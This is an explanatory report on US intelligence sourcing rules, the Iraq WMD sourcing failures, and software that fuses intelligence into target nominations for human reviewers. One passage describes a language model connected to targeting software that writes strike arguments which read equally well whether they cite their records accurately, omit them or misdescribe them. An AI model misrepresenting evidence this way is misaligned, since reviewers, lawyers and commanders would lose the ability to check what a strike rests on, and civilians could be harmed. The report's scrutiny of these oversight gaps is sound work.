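# Intelligence sourcing standards and machine-fused target nominations

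## What is a machine-fused target nomination?

A target nomination is a proposal, submitted for human review, to attack a person, place or object. It is machine-fused when software produces it by combining several intelligence inputs into one output, such as a score, label or ranked list. Its reviewers, who must accept, reject or query it, are intelligence analysts, lawyers and, finally, a commander or an officer acting for one.

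US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran with help from the Maven Smart System, Palantir-built software that combines intelligence feeds and supports targeting. That was ten times what had been possible before, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

Since the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, rules have required American analysts to disclose the sources behind their intelligence assessments and how good those sources are. It is much less clear whether anyone owes the same disclosure to the reviewer of a target nomination that software has put together. The answer depends on what goes into the nomination, what the software does to those inputs and who checks the nomination.

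### Where the information comes from

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *What is Intelligence?* divides collection into six disciplines. Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications and other electronic emissions. Imagery intelligence comes from photographs, radar and electro-optical sensors. Geospatial intelligence combines imagery with other information about places. Measurement and signature intelligence identifies objects and events by their physical traces. Human intelligence comes from people, mostly through overt work by debriefers and military attachés rather than through spies. Open-source intelligence covers publicly available information, including broadcasts, the internet and commercial databases.

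The boundaries affect what a reviewer can infer. Phone location data, for example, might come from an intercept or from a company that sells it, and the two differ in coverage, accuracy and how an adversary could tamper with them. A reviewer who sees only "phone data" on a screen cannot tell which it is.

*How the IC Works*, a page on the US intelligence community's website, explains that newly collected material is "raw" intelligence, meaning that nobody has yet thoroughly examined and evaluated it. Analysts turn it into products based on either one type of collection or all available types. Products based on all available types are called "all-source".

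Targeting also relies on reference databases. The central one in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) is the Modernized Integrated Database, which holds records on installations and other entities of military interest. Designated "responsible producers" control its validated records, and other users have to send them proposed additions or corrections. An entry in such a database is a conclusion that somebody drew earlier from intercepts, photographs or reports, and the place it describes may have changed since. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cited satellite analysis showing that a school hit in the Iranian city of Minab had stood inside a military compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016.

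### From collection to an approved target

Defense One (2026) describes the process in lay terms, using an account by Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*. A commander asks for options. An intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of places such as schools. A specialist matches targets to munitions, and a lawyer advises on the consequences of strikes. Planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff issue the orders.

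The formal version has more checkpoints, and the 2016 standards set it out in eight steps. The standards became public that year, and *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) drew attention to them. The *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (Joint Targeting School, 2026) still covers the same main stages and includes a later edition of the standards, 3370.01D, on its reading list.

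A target nomination begins with development, when staff identify something that performs a function for the adversary. They open an electronic target folder on it and add descriptions, locations, images and an explanation of why it matters. At this stage the proposal is called a "target development nomination". Someone other than the developer reviews it and either returns it with comments or lets it become a candidate target.

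The next step, vetting, checks the accuracy of the supporting intelligence. The military command sends the candidate to intelligence agencies, by default the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency. Each agency votes, within its own field, on whether the place or person does what the folder's compilers believe. It can concur, concur with comments, disagree with reasons, or abstain because it has no intelligence of its own to check against. Under the 2016 standards, the agencies normally receive about 20 candidates at a time and have ten working days to respond, or 48 hours if the request is expedited. At that rate, vetting 1,000 targets would take 50 sessions, though staffs can prepare planned targets long before a war begins.

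A commander can skip vetting. In 2016 the Joint Chiefs of Staff allowed this but advised against it, warning of significantly greater operational risk. Their 2018 doctrine for joint targeting, *Joint Publication 3-60*, treats vetting as "an optional process" for targets that the commander thinks staff could easily mischaracterise or that may have both civilian and military uses. On this view, vetting every target would overload the agencies and leave too little attention for the riskiest cases. The agencies' votes do not bind the commander.

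Validation is a separate check of whether attacking the target would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. Operations staff and lawyers are responsible for it. A legal adviser makes a recommendation, and an authorised officer decides. The lawyer applies the law to the target as the folder describes it, so if the folder contains a factual mistake that vetting missed, or that nobody vetted, the lawyer treats it as fact.

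Validated targets go on a list, with or without restrictions. Commanders' staffs then nominate targets from that list for engagement in a particular period, and the joint force commander approves a final prioritised list. American doctrine therefore uses the word "nomination" at two points, once before the checks and once after them. Both are target nominations in the broad sense, and software could generate either. The difference matters a good deal because a reviewer at the second point may reasonably assume that others have already looked at the evidence.

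This sequence suits targets that planners have known about for some time. For targets that turn up during operations, usually within the current 24-hour cycle, the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe a faster process called "dynamic targeting", in which people have to make the same judgements with much less time to check what their information is based on.

### What fusion software does

The term "data fusion" is older than the current systems. *Data Fusion Lexicon* (White, 1991), a glossary for a panel of US military laboratories, defined it as a process of "association, correlation, and combination" that improves estimates of where something is, what it is and how much of a threat it poses.

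The software first converts its inputs to the same clock, map grid and units. Then it decides which records concern the same object. A radar contact, an intercepted call and a line in a database may all refer to one vehicle or to three, so the program scores the possibilities and chooses one. This step deserves more suspicion than it tends to get. If the program attaches a phone to the wrong building, everything that follows from that match is wrong, and the phone will look like additional supporting evidence.

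Having grouped the records, the software combines them. One standard method, Bayesian combination, starts from the odds that a claim is true and multiplies them by a factor for each new piece of evidence. The factor is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable that evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. In symbols,

posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

Suppose an analyst puts the chance that a certain truck carries a missile launcher at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4. Two reports arrive, each three times as probable if the truck carries a launcher as if it doesn't. Multiplying the odds by three for each report gives 9 to 4, or about 69 per cent. This is correct only if the second report adds information of its own. If it repeats the first, the right odds are 3 to 4, or about 43 per cent, and software that counts both reports makes a claim that is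 more likely false than true look fairly well supported.

Sources are independent when their information does not come from one another or from a shared origin. NATO (2019) defines "correlation" in intelligence as combining data on one subject from independent observations to make the information more reliable or credible. The gain in credibility comes from the independence, which a program that merges records cannot determine unless somebody has recorded where each one came from.

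Three kinds of software do this work, and they differ in how easily a person can see what drove the result.

Rule-based and statistical fusion follow procedures that their designers wrote down, such as the multiplication above or a rule that flags any building with two kinds of evidence against it. An engineer can in principle retrace the calculation and see what each input contributed.

Developers train a learned model on a large set of labelled cases, adjusting millions of internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Given a new image or a bundle of records, the model returns a label and usually a score. It has no written rule such as "recent imagery counts double", so working out why it scored one building above another takes separate analysis. The score also may not be a true probability.

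A language model can use the same records to rank a list of sites or to write a paragraph arguing for a strike on one of them. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, developers connected Anthropic's Claude to Maven in late 2024, and commanders can use the combination to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. A written argument for a strike looks more like an analyst's assessment than a score does, and it reads equally well whether it cites its records accurately, leaves some out or misdescribes them.

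A single nomination can pass through all three. A learned detector might mark an object in an image, and a statistical program might match that object to phone data and a database record. A language model might then write the summary. Source information can be lost at each hand-off. For example, the detector may pass on a label without the date of the image, and the next program cannot recover it.

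### What can go missing

In a written assessment, an analyst who says that a building houses a workshop can cite the sources in a numbered note, add that the main report is several months old, and warn that another report contradicts it. A score of 0.9 or a red marker on a map has no sentence to attach a note to. A reviewer looking at the marker cannot tell whether the inputs are still in the system, perhaps one click away, or whether the software discarded them after producing its result.

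Short review times make this worse. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, who calls the windows in which operators review the intelligence behind a strike "exceedingly small." Feldstein adds that when machines do so much of the integration of intelligence into targeting recommendations, design flaws can easily lead to outsized problems. A fusion program that counts old reports as new ones repeats that error in every nomination it makes, whereas a careless analyst spoils only one folder.

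### Building 14

A fictional case illustrates the difficulty. Software proposes that building 14 on a town map is a rocket workshop. The reviewer's screen shows the building's outline, the label "rocket workshop" and the words "five sources". Those words refer to the following records, each identified by a letter.

| Letter | Source | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| i | Image detection, three days old | Software matched something in a picture to a pattern it had learned |
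| p | Phone location data | Certain phones were near the building, whatever their owners were doing there |
| h | Human-source report, five months old | What one person told a collector |
| d | Database entry, last reviewed six years ago | What an analyst had concluded about the building by then |
| s | Social media post | What the holder of an account chose to publish |

"Five sources" is a correct count of the records, but it would also be correct for five satellite passes on five clear mornings last week, which would be a very different case. The count doesn't show that one record is six years old and another is three days old. The reviewer also can't tell from the count whether the five records are independent, whether any of them is evidence against a workshop, or how well the workshop label would hold up without one of them. The label might depend almost entirely on the image, or it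 might depend almost entirely on the database entry, with the image detection adding little more than that the building is still standing.

An analyst vetting Building 14 would want to know these things to judge whether it is a workshop. The lawyer would want to know how recently anyone had seen it used as one. Does any rule require someone to tell them? Do the systems now in use show this information? Can anyone recover i, p, h, d and s once software has merged them into a single label? What would an on-screen summary of the five have to contain, and would it help a reviewer with only a few minutes catch more mistakes?

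## Why did the United States write sourcing rules after Iraq?

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies told policymakers that Iraq had mobile plants for making biological weapons, and attributed this to multiple sources. Nearly all the information came from one man, who had made it up. The inquiries and legislation that followed led to the US rules on describing sources.

The claim appeared in a National Intelligence Estimate, which sets out the agencies' joint view of a subject. In the same estimate, most of the agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and they put its chemical weapons stockpile at up to 500 tons. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, found no biological stockpiles, no substantial chemical ones and no attempt to revive the nuclear programme after 1991.

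Two official inquiries examined the failure. The first was by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, whose report, *U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), is dated 9 July. According to Kerr's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (2004), the committee found that the main judgments "either overstated, or were not supported by," the underlying reporting. The second was by a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, known as the WMD Commission, which reported in March 2005. Its chapter on Iraq, *Case Study*, follows the source codenamed Curveball from his first interviews to his exposure.

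### Curveball

A foreign intelligence service brought Curveball, an Iraqi chemical engineer, to American attention in early 2000. The service questioned him but would not let US officials do so, saying that he refused to speak to Americans and did not speak English. It passed the results to the Defense HUMINT Service, which collected human intelligence for the Pentagon. Between January 2000 and September 2001, Defense HUMINT sent other agencies almost 100 reports from him.

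Nobody at Defense HUMINT tried to find out whether Curveball was telling the truth. Officials there thought of their service as a "conduit" and left analysts to decide whether his information was credible. An analyst can check from a desk that a story is consistent and technically plausible, but not whether the source witnessed what he describes. The CIA's weapons analysts found Curveball's story plausible, partly because it was so technically detailed. American contractors confirmed that the design he described would work, but this showed only that he could describe a working design.

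Several warnings reached the CIA before the estimate. In May 2000, a Defense Department official on loan to the agency met Curveball for a medical check and noticed that he spoke excellent English and seemed to have a hangover. In early 2001, the foreign service reported that he was "out of control" and that it could not find him. That year, two foreign services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across the route his mobile trailers supposedly took. In April 2002, another service, which believed much of his reporting, told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. The CIA's biological weapons analysts knew about these warnings, but analysts at other agencies did not receive the messages about how hard he was to handle.

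Readers of the estimate learned even less. In December 2000 the agencies cited "credible reporting from a single source" and said they could not confirm it. By October 2002 they had "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, and they attributed their claims about the mobile plants to "multiple sensitive sources". They described Curveball as a defector whom the intelligence community deemed credible, but did not mention that the United States had no direct access to him. By "credible" they apparently meant that his reports were technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would have taken it as a judgement about the man.

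Around the time the estimate went to press, the head of the CIA division that dealt with the foreign intelligence service had lunch with one of its representatives, who said that Curveball had had a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator, and that the service would deny this if anyone asked. The division chief passed the warning on but thought it was "no big deal", because he assumed that the agencies had plenty of other evidence. He did not know how much the estimate depended on Curveball, and the policymakers who read it were unaware of both that dependence and the doubts about him.

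The dispute came to a head at a meeting on 19 December 2002. One of the division's managers argued that nobody had properly vetted Curveball, that his stories had improved suspiciously over time and that he had become less helpful once he secured residence. A CIA weapons analyst argued just as strongly that his information was detailed, accurate and corroborated. The official who had called the meeting deferred to the analyst, and his summary the next day played down the doubts. In late January 2003, a CIA station abroad warned headquarters that nobody had been able to verify Curveball's information.

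Secretary of State Colin Powell still used Curveball's reporting in his speech to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. The National Security Archive, a research organisation, notes that both inquiries traced Powell's claim about biological weapons mainly to Curveball. Powell had spent days trying to remove doubtful material from the speech, but the WMD Commission found no evidence that anyone at the CIA had told him about the doubts over Curveball. The division chief recalled warning the CIA's director, George Tenet, and his deputy, John McLaughlin, but both denied it. The commission did not settle whose memory was right, but it noticed that criticism of Curveball became milder when people put it in writing and as it moved up the hierarchy.

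CIA officers finally questioned Curveball in March 2004. He could not explain why satellite images showed a wall blocking the route he said the mobile weapons labs had used. Travel records had already shown that he was outside Iraq in 1998, when he claimed to have witnessed a fatal accident at one of the plants. In May, more than a year after the invasion, the CIA formally declared his reporting a fabrication and withdrew it.

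### Evidence that seemed to agree

The estimate's "multiple" sources included three other people, who had each supplied one report about mobile plants. One of them recanted in October 2003. Another had come to the Pentagon through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group, and in May 2002 Defense HUMINT issued a notice that this person was a fabricator.

The notice had little effect because Defense HUMINT did not withdraw the original report or attach the warning to it. Analysts had to remember the notice and recognise which reports it applied to. By July 2002 they were using the information again, and it went into the estimate and Powell's speech. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the notice attended two meetings to check the speech, but did not realise that the speech included this source's information.

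Investigators found no connection between Curveball and the exile group, so this is a case of unreliable corroboration. The claim that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger is a better example of two sources with a shared origin. In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign service gave the CIA three reports about it, one of which included what it called the "verbatim text" of a sales agreement. In October 2002, an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome a set of documents about the same deal. Someone who saw both the reports and the documents could easily have thought they supported each other.

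The documents were poor forgeries. They referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. After inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency pointed out the signs of forgery, the CIA examined the documents and agreed. It also concluded that its three earlier reports rested on the same forgeries, which meant they had only ever amounted to one line of evidence. It withdrew all three in April 2003.

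Repetition had a similar effect in the President's Daily Brief, short intelligence articles the president receives each morning. The commission warned that frequent reports on one topic look like confirmation even when they all come from the same person. A source's reports on one subject can also influence judgements on another. Curveball claimed no knowledge of chemical weapons, but an analyst explains in the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* that much of the confidence about chemical weapons "was built on" confidence about biological ones.

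Treating reports from one source as independent can greatly overstate the evidence. Suppose each of 100 reports is 10 per cent more probable if the mobile plants exist than if they don't. One such report barely changes the odds that the plants exist. If software treats all 100 as independent, it multiplies those odds by 1.1 a hundred times, which raises them nearly 14,000-fold. But if one man invented every report, the odds should not change at all.

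### Five failures that can recur

Even genuine information can mislead a reader who does not know its age. A review group reporting to the CIA found that the analysis of Iraq's weapons relied heavily on information from before late 1998, when UN inspectors left Iraq. After that, analysts could barely observe the country.

The Iraq case involved five distinct failures, and each could also occur in a machine-fused target nomination, such as the one for Building 14, the supposed rocket workshop with "five sources".

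| Failure | In the Iraq intelligence | In a target nomination |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden source | "Multiple sensitive sources" stood for one man and three single reports | The screen shows a count of sources but not what they are |
| Hidden doubts | The CIA had warnings about Curveball that Powell never received | The reviewer does not learn that a collector distrusts the human source |
| One source counted as several | Three Niger reports and a set of documents shared one forged origin | The database entry repeats the human source's claim, and the software counts both |
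| Stale information | Much of the evidence dated from before late 1998 | A six-year-old entry supports the label, without its date |
| Withdrawn report still in use | Analysts reused a known fabricator's report | An agency withdraws a record, but the score based on it stays the same |

A rule that prevents one of these failures may not prevent the others. If the estimate had accurately cited every one of Curveball's reports, readers might have found the evidence for the mobile plants more convincing. They also needed to know that all the reports came from one man.

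### From the inquiries to the directives

Congress passed the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* in December of that year, after the Senate report but before the WMD Commission had finished. The Act responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 as well as to Iraq, and it created the post of Director of National Intelligence to lead the agencies. Section 1019 gave the director 180 days to make a person or office responsible for the quality of finished intelligence. That person or office must regularly review analytic products but may not help write them. Each review should cover whether the products "properly describe the quality and reliability of underlying sources" and properly separate intelligence from analysts' assumptions.

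This wording provides for checks on how well analysts describe their sources, but it does not directly entitle a reader to see those sources. The duty applies to intelligence products, and the wording does not mention targets.

The WMD Commission wanted to go further. In *Analysis*, its chapter on improving analysts' work, it recommended citations in all finished intelligence so that readers could check particular statements. It argued that law and science already required such citations. It also said that a general label such as "diplomatic reporting" was not enough for an official who had to act quickly, and that readers should be able to open at least part of the original report where security allowed.

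The commission also asked for a system that would store a sourced copy of every assessment. If an agency later withdrew a report or changed its view of it, the system would flag the report and every assessment that cited it. The intelligence agencies had no electronic way to find which papers relied on a bad source, although lawyers had used databases with this kind of tracking for decades.

Some analysts might fear that readers would go straight to the raw reports and second-guess the analysis, but the commission did not think that was necessarily bad. The CIA's operations directorate guarded its most sensitive reports closely, often with good reason. But people who could read an assessment usually already had clearance for the reports behind it, so the commission did not think secrecy fully explained the lack of progress.

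The director's office turned these ideas into directives in 2007. Directive 203, dated 21 June, sets the analytic standards. The Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues Directives on Analytical Standards, DOCEX* quotes its instruction that analysts should not distort assessments to support a policy. Directive 206, on sourcing, followed on 17 October. It required "consistent and structured sourcing information" for all significant reporting on which a product's judgements depend, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues Directives on History, Sourcing, Priorities*. One stated purpose was to help readers understand the quantity and quality of the information behind an analysis.

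The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) approved a revised Directive 203 in January 2015. ODNI's *Objectivity* lists the directive's nine standards for analysts' methods, the first of which is to describe the quality and credibility of "underlying sources, data and methodologies". Section 1019 had mentioned only sources. Adding data and methodologies could matter for software, whose output depends on them as much as on any single report. ODNI also reissued Directive 206 in 2015, according to *Show Your Work*, a newsletter guide to the directive by pangearesearch.

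These standards also had origins before Iraq. In *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges*, James Marchio, a longtime ODNI evaluator who led the 2014 rewrite of Directive 203, traces many of the reforms to experiments in the 1970s. The WMD Commission noted that analysts generally already had to provide their sources for internal review. Directive 206 made the sourcing visible to readers as well.

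### Did the sources matter most?

One objection is that these rules address a secondary problem. The WMD Commission concluded that the error about biological weapons stemmed "first and foremost" from strong assumptions about Iraq. RAND quotes the commission's finding that analysts were "too wedded to their assumptions about Saddam's intentions."

Much of the evidence suggests that better descriptions of the sources would probably not have changed the analysts' minds. The CIA's biological weapons analysts had seen the early warnings about Curveball and still trusted him. When they learned about the wall, they speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary structure to deceive satellites. The main evidence for a nuclear programme was a purchase of aluminium tubes, which most agencies believed were for enriching uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq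 had declared to inspectors in 1996, but analysts explained this away.

Other critics blame policymakers. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, 2018) reviews their arguments and recounts an email exchange from the Senate report. The one American official who had met Curveball raised concerns about him, and a CIA manager replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said or didn't say". The Toledo Blade (2004) printed part of the reply when the report came out. The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had altered the analysts' judgements, but that finding does not address the manager's point about whether anyone would listen to such concerns.

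In the same email, though, the manager added that "we owe somebody a sentence or two of warning". The commission took a similar view of the estimate. It said that policymakers given a full description of Curveball might still have believed him, but would at least have known the risk. Assumptions are a better explanation for why the CIA's analysts believed him than for why people outside the CIA did. The division chief would have had reason to press his warning harder if he had known that the biological weapons case depended on this one source. Powell was already looking for weak evidence to remove, and could have recognized Curveball's claims as weak if he had been given an accurate account of him.

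## What do Directives 203 and 206 require?

Directive 203 sets standards for intelligence analysis in general, and Directive 206 sets rules for presenting the sources. Together, they require analysts to cite the sources their judgements depend on and describe what makes each one more or less trustworthy. Analysts are "strongly encouraged", but not required, to explain how good the sources are as a whole. Readers in 2002 could have learned from such an explanation that the evidence for Iraq's mobile plants came almost entirely from one man.

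In both directives, "shall" and "must" impose a duty, while "should" expresses an expectation that an analyst can depart from with good reason. Much of the detail in Directive 203 uses "should".

### The standards in Directive 203

James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, signed the current version of Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), on 2 January 2015. It applies to all the intelligence agencies' analytic products, but not to purely law enforcement information. Analysts adapt how they apply the standards to each product's purpose, sources, deadline and readers. This presumably gives an analyst with an hour to write a warning more latitude than a team spending months on a National Intelligence Estimate.

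Every product has to meet five standards. It must be objective, which means that its analysts examine their own assumptions and consider contrary information. It must be independent of political considerations. It must reach readers in time for them to act on it. It must draw on all available intelligence, and its analysts should identify critical gaps. Finally, it must follow nine "tradecraft standards":

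| Tradecraft standard | What analysts should do |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources | Describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methodologies |
| 2. Uncertainty | Express how uncertain the main judgements are and explain why |
| 3. Information and judgement | Separate what the intelligence reports contain from what analysts assume or conclude |
| 4. Alternatives | Assess other plausible explanations or outcomes |
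| 5. Relevance | Address what the information means for the reader |
| 6. Argument | Put the main message first, support it and acknowledge contrary information |
| 7. Change | Explain whether a judgement differs from earlier ones |
| 8. Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgements possible, including difficult ones |
| 9. Visuals | Use maps, charts and images where they help |

The standard on visuals lets analysts present an entire product visually, but its analytic content should still meet the other standards. An analyst who replaces a paragraph with a map should therefore still describe the quality of the sources.

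Under the standard on sources, analysts should identify the sources and methods behind their judgements and describe whatever affects a source's quality and credibility. ODNI's examples include accuracy, completeness, age, technical details of collection, and the possibility that an adversary hid or faked something. They also include a source's access to the information, motives, possible bias and expertise, and whether anyone has validated the source. An analyst who described Curveball to this standard would have had to mention that nobody had properly vetted him.

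This standard's title refers to "data, and methodologies" as well as sources, but ODNI's list of factors covers only sources. An analyst who relies on a statistical model should therefore identify it, but Directive 203 does not specify whether to give readers the model's error rate or the age of its data.

### Words for probability

The standard on uncertainty covers how likely something is and how confident analysts are in the basis for their judgement. Analysts should explain what causes the uncertainty, such as old information or a gap in their knowledge, and how it affects the analysis. Where appropriate, they should also name developments that would make them more or less certain.

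Analysts who express a probability in words must use one of two sets of terms. Both sets have the same numerical ranges.

| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
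| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

ODNI strongly encourages analysts to keep to one set of terms. If they mix the two sets, they must add a note that the paired terms mean the same thing.

An error about sources can easily change the word an analyst chooses. In the earlier truck example, counting one report twice raised the probability from about 43 to about 69 per cent, so an analyst who made that mistake would write "likely" instead of "unlikely". A reader could not tell why from the word alone.

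Confidence is separate from likelihood because it depends on the evidence and reasoning behind an estimate. Someone who has examined a coin and found it fair can be highly confident that the chance of heads is 50 per cent. To avoid confusion, analysts must not combine a confidence level, such as "high confidence", with a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

It is unclear how closely analysts follow the scale. A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national security website, who has written and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used it. The contributor thinks the scale requires more precision than anyone can achieve in forecasting human behaviour. This is one person's recollection, and it is hard to interpret because the contributor also reports that analysts frequently write "likely" and "unlikely", which are both on the scale. Perhaps analysts use these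 words without thinking of the percentages, in which case a reader who looks up "likely" in the table may find a range the writer did not intend.

### Separating information from judgement

Under the third tradecraft standard, a reader should be able to tell which statements come from the underlying intelligence and which are the analyst's own. ODNI divides the analyst's own statements into assumptions, which are suppositions used to frame or support an argument, and judgements, which are conclusions drawn from the intelligence, the analysis and the assumptions.

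Analysts should state an assumption explicitly when the argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap in the information. They should also explain what would happen to the judgement if the assumption were wrong. Where appropriate, they should identify signs that would change the judgement.

Images showed a wall across the route that Curveball's trailers supposedly took, but CIA analysts could go on believing him because they assumed the wall was temporary. Under the current standard, they should cite the images accurately, tell readers about that assumption, and explain that a permanent wall would undermine the source.

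Each agency must run a programme that evaluates its products against the standards, and ODNI reviews products from across the agencies. ODNI also has an Analytic Ombuds, an official who handles analysts' concerns about bias, political pressure or poor use of the standards. Analysts outside ODNI normally have to try their own agency's procedures first. Directive 203 has no equivalent procedure for a reader who thinks an assessment describes its sources badly.

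### The four devices in Directive 206

Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, turns the general standard on sources into rules for what analytic products should include about their sources. The current version dates from 22 January 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists' index, *Intelligence Community Directives*. ODNI says the rules are mainly meant to help readers find the sources and judge their quality and scope for themselves. Analysts should avoid exhaustive lists.

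The rules apply to "covered analytic products", which are types of product that agencies distribute to convey assessments and that draw mainly on intelligence reports, diplomatic reports or public information. Each agency nominates its own product types, and ODNI keeps a central list that it must update every year. Whether a target nomination falls under Directive 206 therefore depends partly on which product types the agencies have nominated. ODNI's Directive 208, *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products*, is worded more broadly and calls for sourcing in accordance with Directive 206 in "all analytic products".

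A "source" can be a person, a document, a database, a single data record or a tweet. Analysts have four devices for telling readers about one:

| Device | What it gives the reader | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Source reference citation | The details needed to identify and find a source | Mandatory |
| Appended reference citation | Background or further reading | Optional |
| Source descriptor | What makes one source more or less trustworthy | Mandatory, in the main text or the citation |
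| Source summary statement | An overall account of the sources | Strongly encouraged |

A source reference citation is a numbered endnote. Analysts must add one whenever the text directly cites a source, and whenever a specific part of the analysis depends on one. That includes a judgement, an estimate, an alternative view and a confidence level. The note must contain:

- the classification of the note itself
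- the author, agency or other originator
- an identifier that leads unambiguously to the source
- the title
- the date of issue, publication or posting
- the page number, if there is one
- the classification of the information that the analyst used
- the classification of the whole source
- a source descriptor, unless the main text already has one

If a reader who looked up the source would not see why it was relevant, the analyst must explain this in the text.

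Analysts should cite the most original source that presents the information in a form suitable for analysis. If a briefing paper repeats an embassy report, for example, they should cite the embassy report. This makes repetition easier to notice, since two papers that copied the same report lead back to one citation. But analysts can only cite sources they have access to. Those who had the CIA's three Niger reports, but not the forged documents behind them, could have cited only the reports.

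An appended reference citation identifies material that is related to the analysis but does not support any particular part of it. It goes in a separate list after the main notes, with a short explanation of why it is there. Analysts must not use these citations merely to show how much they have read.

### Describing one source

Source descriptors cover the same kinds of factors as Directive 203's standard on sources, such as access, motives and possible deception. Analysts should preferably put them in the main text, where readers are more likely to see them. If they leave one out, they must put it in the endnote.

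The date in a citation is the date of publication, which can be much later than the events or observations that the source describes. When the gap is significant, the descriptor should make it clear. ODNI does not set a threshold in days or months, and a sensible one would depend on the subject. A ten-year-old survey of a mountain range may still be good evidence, but a report of where a truck is parked may be out of date within a day.

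For intelligence and diplomatic sources, analysts must take the descriptor from the source document. If they change it substantially, they must say so and explain why. The rule makes it harder for an analyst to make a doubtful source sound better, but a descriptor starts out only as good as the collector's account. If Defense HUMINT had written a descriptor of Curveball without mentioning that nobody there had checked his story, an analyst could have copied it faithfully and still misled the reader. For public information, analysts can write their own descriptors unless the material comes from an intelligence agency's open-source report.

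### Describing the sources together

A source summary statement should cover four things:

- the strengths and weaknesses of the source base
- which sources matter most to the key judgements
- which sources meaningfully corroborate or conflict with one another
- any subject expertise that analysts drew on

ODNI notes that a summary becomes more important as the product or its sources become more complex, or as the number of sources grows, but it never becomes compulsory. An analyst could cite 40 sources, give each one an accurate descriptor and comply with Directive 206 without explaining how they fit together. Directive 203 is slightly firmer because it says summaries "should be used", but this is still an expectation rather than a duty.

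ODNI does not explain this choice. A compulsory summary would add little to a short note with one source, and analysts might start filling it with stock phrases. But a reader would most naturally learn from the summary that several sources are really one. Even for the summary, neither directive defines "meaningfully corroborative" or tells analysts to check whether sources that agree have a shared origin. Read carefully, the phrase requires independent sources, but an analyst in a hurry could take it to mean only that the reports match.

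### A worked example

Suppose that in mid-October an analyst writes about wheat exports from a fictional country, Norland. The analyst has an embassy report, some official statistics and a newspaper article.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Judgement | Norland will likely ban wheat exports by the end of December. The trade minister has drafted a ban,¹ and state grain stocks are low.² |
| Citation for source 1 | 1. (Unclassified) US Embassy in Norland, report NOR-0417, "Trade Ministry Drafts Wheat Export Ban" (title unclassified), 3 October, p. 2. Information used: unclassified. Whole report: confidential. |
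| Descriptor for source 1 | An official who helped to draft the ban. The official opposes it and may have exaggerated its progress to provoke foreign objections. |
| Descriptor for source 2 | The ministry published these figures on 20 September but counted the stocks in March, before the harvest. |
| Source summary | The judgement depends mainly on one official with direct access to the draft. A newspaper article agrees,³ but its unnamed source is probably the same official, so it adds little. The stock figures are out of date and give weaker support. We found no conflicting reports. An agricultural economist reviewed the figures. |

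An analyst who writes "likely" commits to a probability between 55 and 80 per cent. A reader with the right access can use the citation to find the embassy report. The embassy supplied the description of the official. Without the descriptor for source 2, a reader who saw the September date in its citation might assume that the figures took account of the harvest.

The three endnotes on their own would look like three separate pieces of evidence. In this example, the reader can learn only from the summary that two of them probably come from one person. The analyst could delete the summary without breaking Directive 206.

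### Leaving sources out or adding them later

Agencies can give readers less than the full sourcing for several reasons, most obviously secrecy. If a full endnote would have a higher classification than the main text, the analyst can leave out some of its elements, as long as someone with access to the right system could still find the source. When an agency prepares a less secret version for a wider audience, it should keep the sourcing where it can, but it may have to shorten or remove it. Some citations are reduced to a bare identifier. Agencies remove all sourcing before they release a product to the public.

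Directive 208 requires the facts, judgements, confidence levels and probabilities in a less classified version of a report to be consistent with those in the original. This stops an agency from changing its conclusions for different audiences. But it also means that readers of the less classified version will see the same "high confidence" with much less information about what supports it.

Agencies can also ask ODNI to exempt a type of product from particular provisions. They have to apply in writing and explain which "mission critical circumstances" will consistently prevent compliance. Analysts would then not have to justify the exemption each time they published a product of that type.

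Under a separate clause, an agency can distribute a product without full sourcing when it cannot complete the sourcing in time. ODNI's examples are urgent needs in a crisis and "time-sensitive or unit-level military operations". The agency must then reissue the product with the sourcing as soon as feasible and within 30 days.

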